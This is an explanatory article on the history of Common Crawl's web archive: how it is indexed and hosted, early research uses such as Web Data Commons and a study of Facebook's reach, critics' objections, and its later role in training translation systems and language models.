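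The index listed the web addresses in the archive and where each page was stored. It was a huge file, so its designer arranged it as a B-tree, which works rather like a dictionary with a guide to which words are on which pages. A program reads a short block at the top, which gives the location of a smaller section, and so on until it reaches the right addresses. S3 lets a program request only certain bytes of a file, so nobody had to download the whole index to look up an address.

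The same method worked for the pages. Common Crawl had compressed each page separately inside its ARC file, so a program could use a page's position to fetch and unpack that page alone. Users could look up a single address, a whole site or every site under an ending such as .org, so a small project on one site no longer needed a cluster of machines.

### Hosting in 2026

Amazon still hosts the archive free of charge, through what it now calls the Open Data Sponsorship Program. The archive is the program's most heavily used data set, according to *Common Crawl Foundation*, Common Crawl's profile on the website of the International Internet Preservation Consortium, an association of web archives. Common Crawl's *Get Started* says that the files are in Northern Virginia and that anyone can process them on Amazon's machines or download them over the web for free.

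Direct access to the files through S3 has become stricter since Smith described it in 2014. Programs that read the files this way must now authenticate with an Amazon account, as a Common Crawl user pointed out in *Assistance Required* (2025) to someone whose anonymous download had failed. Ordinary web downloads do not require an account.

Since April 2026, Common Crawl has also kept parts of the archive on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. It calls this experimental. By September it had copied the April, May and June 2026 crawls there, with the same folder layout as on Amazon so that people could use their existing programs with few changes.

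## Who used the early data, and what did critics say?

One of the first users was Elbaz's own company, Factual. Almost two years before Common Crawl opened its archive to the public, Factual analyzed the pages of 4 million websites and published some statistics. Search Engine Land's *Fun Stats* reported them, apparently in December 2009. Google Analytics, which counts a site's visitors, ran on 28% of the sites, and AdSense, the product Elbaz had sold to Google, ran on 12%. Only 5% linked to Facebook or Twitter.

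According to MIT Technology Review, TinEye, a search engine that finds web images similar to a given picture, also used early Common Crawl data to get started. The magazine doesn't explain how. If the report is right, TinEye, which opened in 2008, got the data well before the public could. The crawler mostly skipped images, so TinEye probably used the pages to locate pictures and then downloaded them itself.

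### Web Data Commons

The largest early research project was Web Data Commons, which Christian Bizer (2012) announced on March 22, 2012. Two German universities, the Freie Universität Berlin and the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, extracted structured data from Common Crawl's pages. Structured data is labels that website owners put into a page's code so that programs can tell what the text means. For example, a label can identify "$30" next to a kettle as its price, which a program would otherwise have to guess. Search engines use these labels to add details to their results.

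Website owners had three main formats to choose from. Microformats offered a fixed set of terms, RDFa could describe almost anything, and Microdata was newer and came with HTML5. The researchers divided the ARC files among rented EC2 machines and ran the pages through Any23, a free program that recognizes all three. For each labeled fact, Any23 recorded the thing, the property, its value and the address of the page. The kettle's record would contain "kettle", "price", "$30" and the address of the shop's page.

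Bizer then moved to the University of Mannheim, where the project processed the 2012 crawl. Bizer, Eckert and colleagues reported in *Deployment of RDFa, Microdata, and Microformats on the Web* that this took 100 machines a little over two days (5,636 machine-hours) and cost $398.72 at Amazon's reduced rate for spare capacity. The files came to 48 TB, so each machine processed about 8.5 GB an hour. That total is only about half of what Common Crawl lists for the 2012 crawl, so the team may have used only some of the files. Common Crawl had estimated $150 for a simple job on a similar amount of data, but searching the code of every page for labels evidently took more work.

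The team found structured data on 369 million of the 3 billion pages (12.3%) and on 2.29 million of the 40.6 million websites (5.6%).

| Format | Websites | Pages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microformats | 1,798,782 | 158 million |
| RDFa | 519,379 | 169 million |
| Microdata | 140,312 | 97 million |
| Any of the three | 2.29 million | 369 million |

Microformats were on nearly three times as many sites as RDFa and Microdata combined, even though the big search engines and social networks were promoting those two. But the average site with Microdata had about 690 pages that used it, compared with 88 for Microformats, so the newer format had caught on mainly at large sites, such as eBay, Microsoft and Apple. The crawl included 99 of the 100 most visited websites, and about three quarters of the 100 had structured data.

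Until then, as Bizer and colleagues pointed out, only the big search companies could produce such figures, and nobody outside could check them. Web Data Commons published everything it extracted. The new data Bizer announced in December 2012 included indexes, so people could find one site's data without downloading all 7.3 billion records. This was close to what Elbaz had hoped for, because somebody else had refined the raw pages and, in this case, also given away the result.

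### Did the crawler miss the product pages?

The first serious criticism of the project came four days after its launch, from Martin Hepp, a professor at the Bundeswehr University in Munich who had developed GoodRelations, a vocabulary for describing products and offers. Web Data Commons had found 23,825 GoodRelations offers in RDFa, but Hepp knew of a few sites that together had about 25 million, a thousand times as many.

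In April, Hepp (2012) suggested an explanation: Common Crawl chose pages by PageRank, and shops put their structured data on product pages, which few other sites link to. Hepp's example was the furniture shop Wayfair, which had RDFa only on its two million product pages. An online tool gave Wayfair's home page a PageRank of 5 out of 10, a category page 3 and the page for a single lamp 0. A crawler that skipped the product pages would find no RDFa on the site.

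The tool only approximated Google's scores, and Common Crawl calculated its own. But the argument doesn't depend on the exact numbers, because even a home page with a high score can pass on very little of it to each of two million product pages.

Three people answered Hepp:

- Bizer (2012) replied that the project had promised only "a fair portion" of the web's structured data, along with a list of sites that others could crawl more deeply. He invited Hepp to change the crawler's ranking method himself, since its source code was available. This was less generous than it sounds. Five months earlier, Common Crawl had said that its crawling system depended on internal software and was not yet in a state that outsiders could use.
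- Peter Mika (2012), of Yahoo, defended the use of PageRank. Search engines also favor pages that are likely to rank high, he wrote, and a strong home page passes some of its score on to the pages below it. His own complaint was that Common Crawl did not publish its scores or its link graph.
- Hannes Mühleisen (2012), who worked on Web Data Commons with Bizer, called Common Crawl the best source so far, with about 5% of the indexed web. He also pointed to 133,541 pages with GoodRelations data from 1,638 sites as evidence that the crawler went deep into some of them.

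Mühleisen's figures work out to an average of about 82 pages per site, far too few to cover a shop with two million products. Hepp was right that nobody should use the crawl to count the offers on the web. The share of websites with structured data is a safer figure, because a large shop counts only once however many of its pages are missing. Two errors still affect that share, and the crawl data can't be used to tell which is larger. A shop whose product pages are all missing counts as having no structured data, which makes the share too low, while a crawl that favors popular sites makes it too high, because those sites use more structured data.

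In 2016, Hepp repeated the criticism on a mailing list and cited a study of online shops he had worked on in the meantime.

### Facebook on a fifth of the web

Matthew Berk, a search engineer, used Common Crawl to measure how far Facebook had spread. MarTech's *Facebook’s Grip On The Web* reported his results in 2012. Berk examined about 1.3 billion addresses and found at least one Facebook address on 21.7% of the pages. He found 471 million Facebook addresses in total, of which 3.5 million were unique. Most of the Facebook addresses were for Like and Share buttons and similar tools.

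MarTech reports 242 million pages with a Facebook address, which is 21.7% of 1.1 billion, not 1.3 billion. Perhaps Berk left out addresses that had no usable page. He also found Open Graph tags, Facebook's labels for structured data, on almost 8% of pages. Web Data Commons counted these tags as RDFa but found RDFa of any kind on only 5.6% of pages, so the two projects must have used different pages or different counting rules.

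Berk guessed that Facebook's share was rising fast, though he had no earlier figure to compare it with. Factual's 2009 figure of 5% isn't comparable, because Factual counted websites and Berk counted pages.

The study began as a personal project and led to funding for a startup, Lucky Oyster, according to MIT Technology Review. Lucky Oyster was meant to help people find useful information in their social data, such as their friends' recommendations. Berk wrote in *Towards Social Discovery* (2012) that until very recently, the cost of getting enough pages for such a study would have discouraged almost anyone.

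But Common Crawl could not supply the social data itself. Berk noted that the robots.txt file for Facebook's data service blocked every crawler from the entire service. He could count links to Facebook from the rest of the web but could not see what people did there.

Ben Zhao, a computer scientist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, made the same point to MIT Technology Review. He knew of nowhere else to get a large, fresh crawl, but he said it would poorly cover some of the most valuable parts of the web because many social sites limited how fast anyone could access their content. Researchers had to ask the companies for data and accept whatever they provided. Startups had less chance of getting any because the companies might see them as competitors. Common Crawl could do little about this, since it obeyed robots.txt and deliberately fetched pages slowly. Facebook was still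 blocking its crawler when Baack wrote about Common Crawl in 2024.

### The code contest

In the summer of 2012, Common Crawl held a contest to get more people to try the data. It had two themes, job trends and social impact, according to Danny Sullivan's *Common Crawl Makes New Web Data Available, Launches Coding Contest*. Sullivan disclosed that he was an unpaid adviser to Common Crawl. Each of the three prizes included $1,000 in cash. The winners would also get $500 to spend on Amazon's cloud (Common Crawl, 2012), which would have paid for three simple passes over the archive.

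Nobody entered the job trends category. Its prize went to the runner-up in a public vote, according to Common Crawl's *Winners of the Code Contest!* (2012), which named these winners on September 18:

- **Linking Entities to Wikipedia** won the public vote. It worked out what a word probably meant from the links to Wikipedia on other pages. If 70 of 100 links with the text "jaguar" led to the article on the car maker and 30 to the one on the animal, for example, "jaguar" would mean the car with a probability of 70%. Elbaz's first company had tried to solve the same problem in 1998.
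- **French Open Data**, the runner-up, mapped the organizations involved in open data in France and the links between them.
- **Online Sentiment Towards Congressional Bills** won the social impact prize. It matched web pages with bills in the US Congress to find out what people online thought of them.

The data suited the first entry best, because it needed many links but not all of them, and it mattered little if some were two years old. The third entry's task was harder, because much of the discussion of new laws was on social networks that the crawler could not access. Pete Warden, one of the judges, hoped the third entry would let ordinary people's views influence Congress, but people who write about bills on public websites are not representative of voters.

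Web Data Commons got only an honorable mention. Within months, Common Crawl and SURFsara, a Dutch computing center, organized a second contest, named after Common Crawl's adviser Peter Norvig. Three people from the University of Twente won it, as Common Crawl announced in *The Winners of The Norvig Web Data Science Award* (2013).

### Too small and too old to challenge Google?

Many early readers judged Common Crawl as a possible rival to Google. After the launch in November 2011, ArnoldIT wrote that it would have to "ramp up their numbers" before it could really claim to provide access to the web. Common Crawl replied that it was not trying to replace Google and cared more about the quality of its pages than their number.

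Five billion pages were enough to work out what a word like "jaguar" means, but the crawl's size was a more serious limit for a general search engine. People often search for obscure things, and a search engine can't return a page that isn't in the crawl.

The age of the pages was a bigger problem. In *Free 5 Billion Page Web Index Now Available from Common Crawl Foundation*, a thread that pooyak (2011) started on the forum Hacker News, one commenter thought Google was probably several orders of magnitude better at crawling than everyone else combined, and gave freshness as an example. Common Crawl's newest pages were then more than a year old. Mika also complained in April 2012 about the two-year gap between crawls. The promised monthly updates did not begin until 2014.

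Old pages were still useful for some research. *On the Ubiquity of Web Tracking*, a 2016 study, used more than 3.5 billion pages from the 2012 crawl to find out which outside companies could follow people from site to site. It covered over 41 million domains, more than ten times as many as earlier studies of its kind.

The press nevertheless expected new search engines. Slashdot's *Common Crawl Foundation Providing Data For Search Researchers* (2011) told readers who wanted to challenge Google that "you can't use the excuse that you can't afford it". In January 2013, MIT Technology Review's headline suggested that the archive might produce "the next Google". Benton (2013), summarizing The Verge's article for journalists, more modestly mentioned local or specialized search engines.

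No serious rival to Google seems to have come out of Common Crawl. Baack mentions Common Search, a nonprofit search engine project that ended in 2018. Common Crawl took the idea for its current way of ranking websites from that project.

Blekko's history suggests that a lack of pages was not the only obstacle to competing with Google. Blekko was well funded, had its own crawl and, according to Common Crawl, employed engineers who had worked at Google and Yahoo, but it did not displace Google, and IBM bought it in 2015. Its co-founder Rich Skrenta told MIT Technology Review that startups had been asking blekko for large collections of web data and could now get them from Common Crawl. So startups wanted the data, but a search engine also needs fresh pages, a good ranking method, enough machines to answer millions of queries, and users willing to switch.

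### From translation to language models

Hepp criticized the crawl in 2012 but conceded that choosing pages by PageRank might be fine for linguistics or for "training machine-learning components", which turned out to be the crawl's most important uses.

In 2013 Jason Smith, Philipp Koehn and colleagues published *Dirt Cheap Web-Scale Parallel Text from the Common Crawl*. They collected pages that existed in more than one language to train translation software. Much of the text seems to have come from hotel booking sites. Researchers outside Google now had web-scale material for translation, which Elbaz had used as his example.

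Large language models, which learn to write by predicting the next piece of a text, need far more. For GPT-3, released in 2020, OpenAI collected about 500 billion tokens (words or parts of words), more than 80% of them from a filtered version of Common Crawl. Common Crawl made up a smaller share of the text used in training, about 60%, because OpenAI drew more heavily on smaller sources it considered better, such as Wikipedia. Baack reviewed 47 language models published between 2019 and October 2023 and found that at least 30 (64%) had used Common Crawl. The true number may be higher, since some companies did not disclose their data.

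However, these models learned little from the pages described here. According to Baack, their developers usually started with the latest crawl and worked backward, seldom using crawls from before 2017.

Publishers began to object to this use of their work. In November 2025 Alex Reisner reported in The Atlantic that the archive contained paywalled articles and that Common Crawl had misled publishers who asked it to remove their material. Common Crawl denied misleading them and said its crawler did not go behind paywalls.
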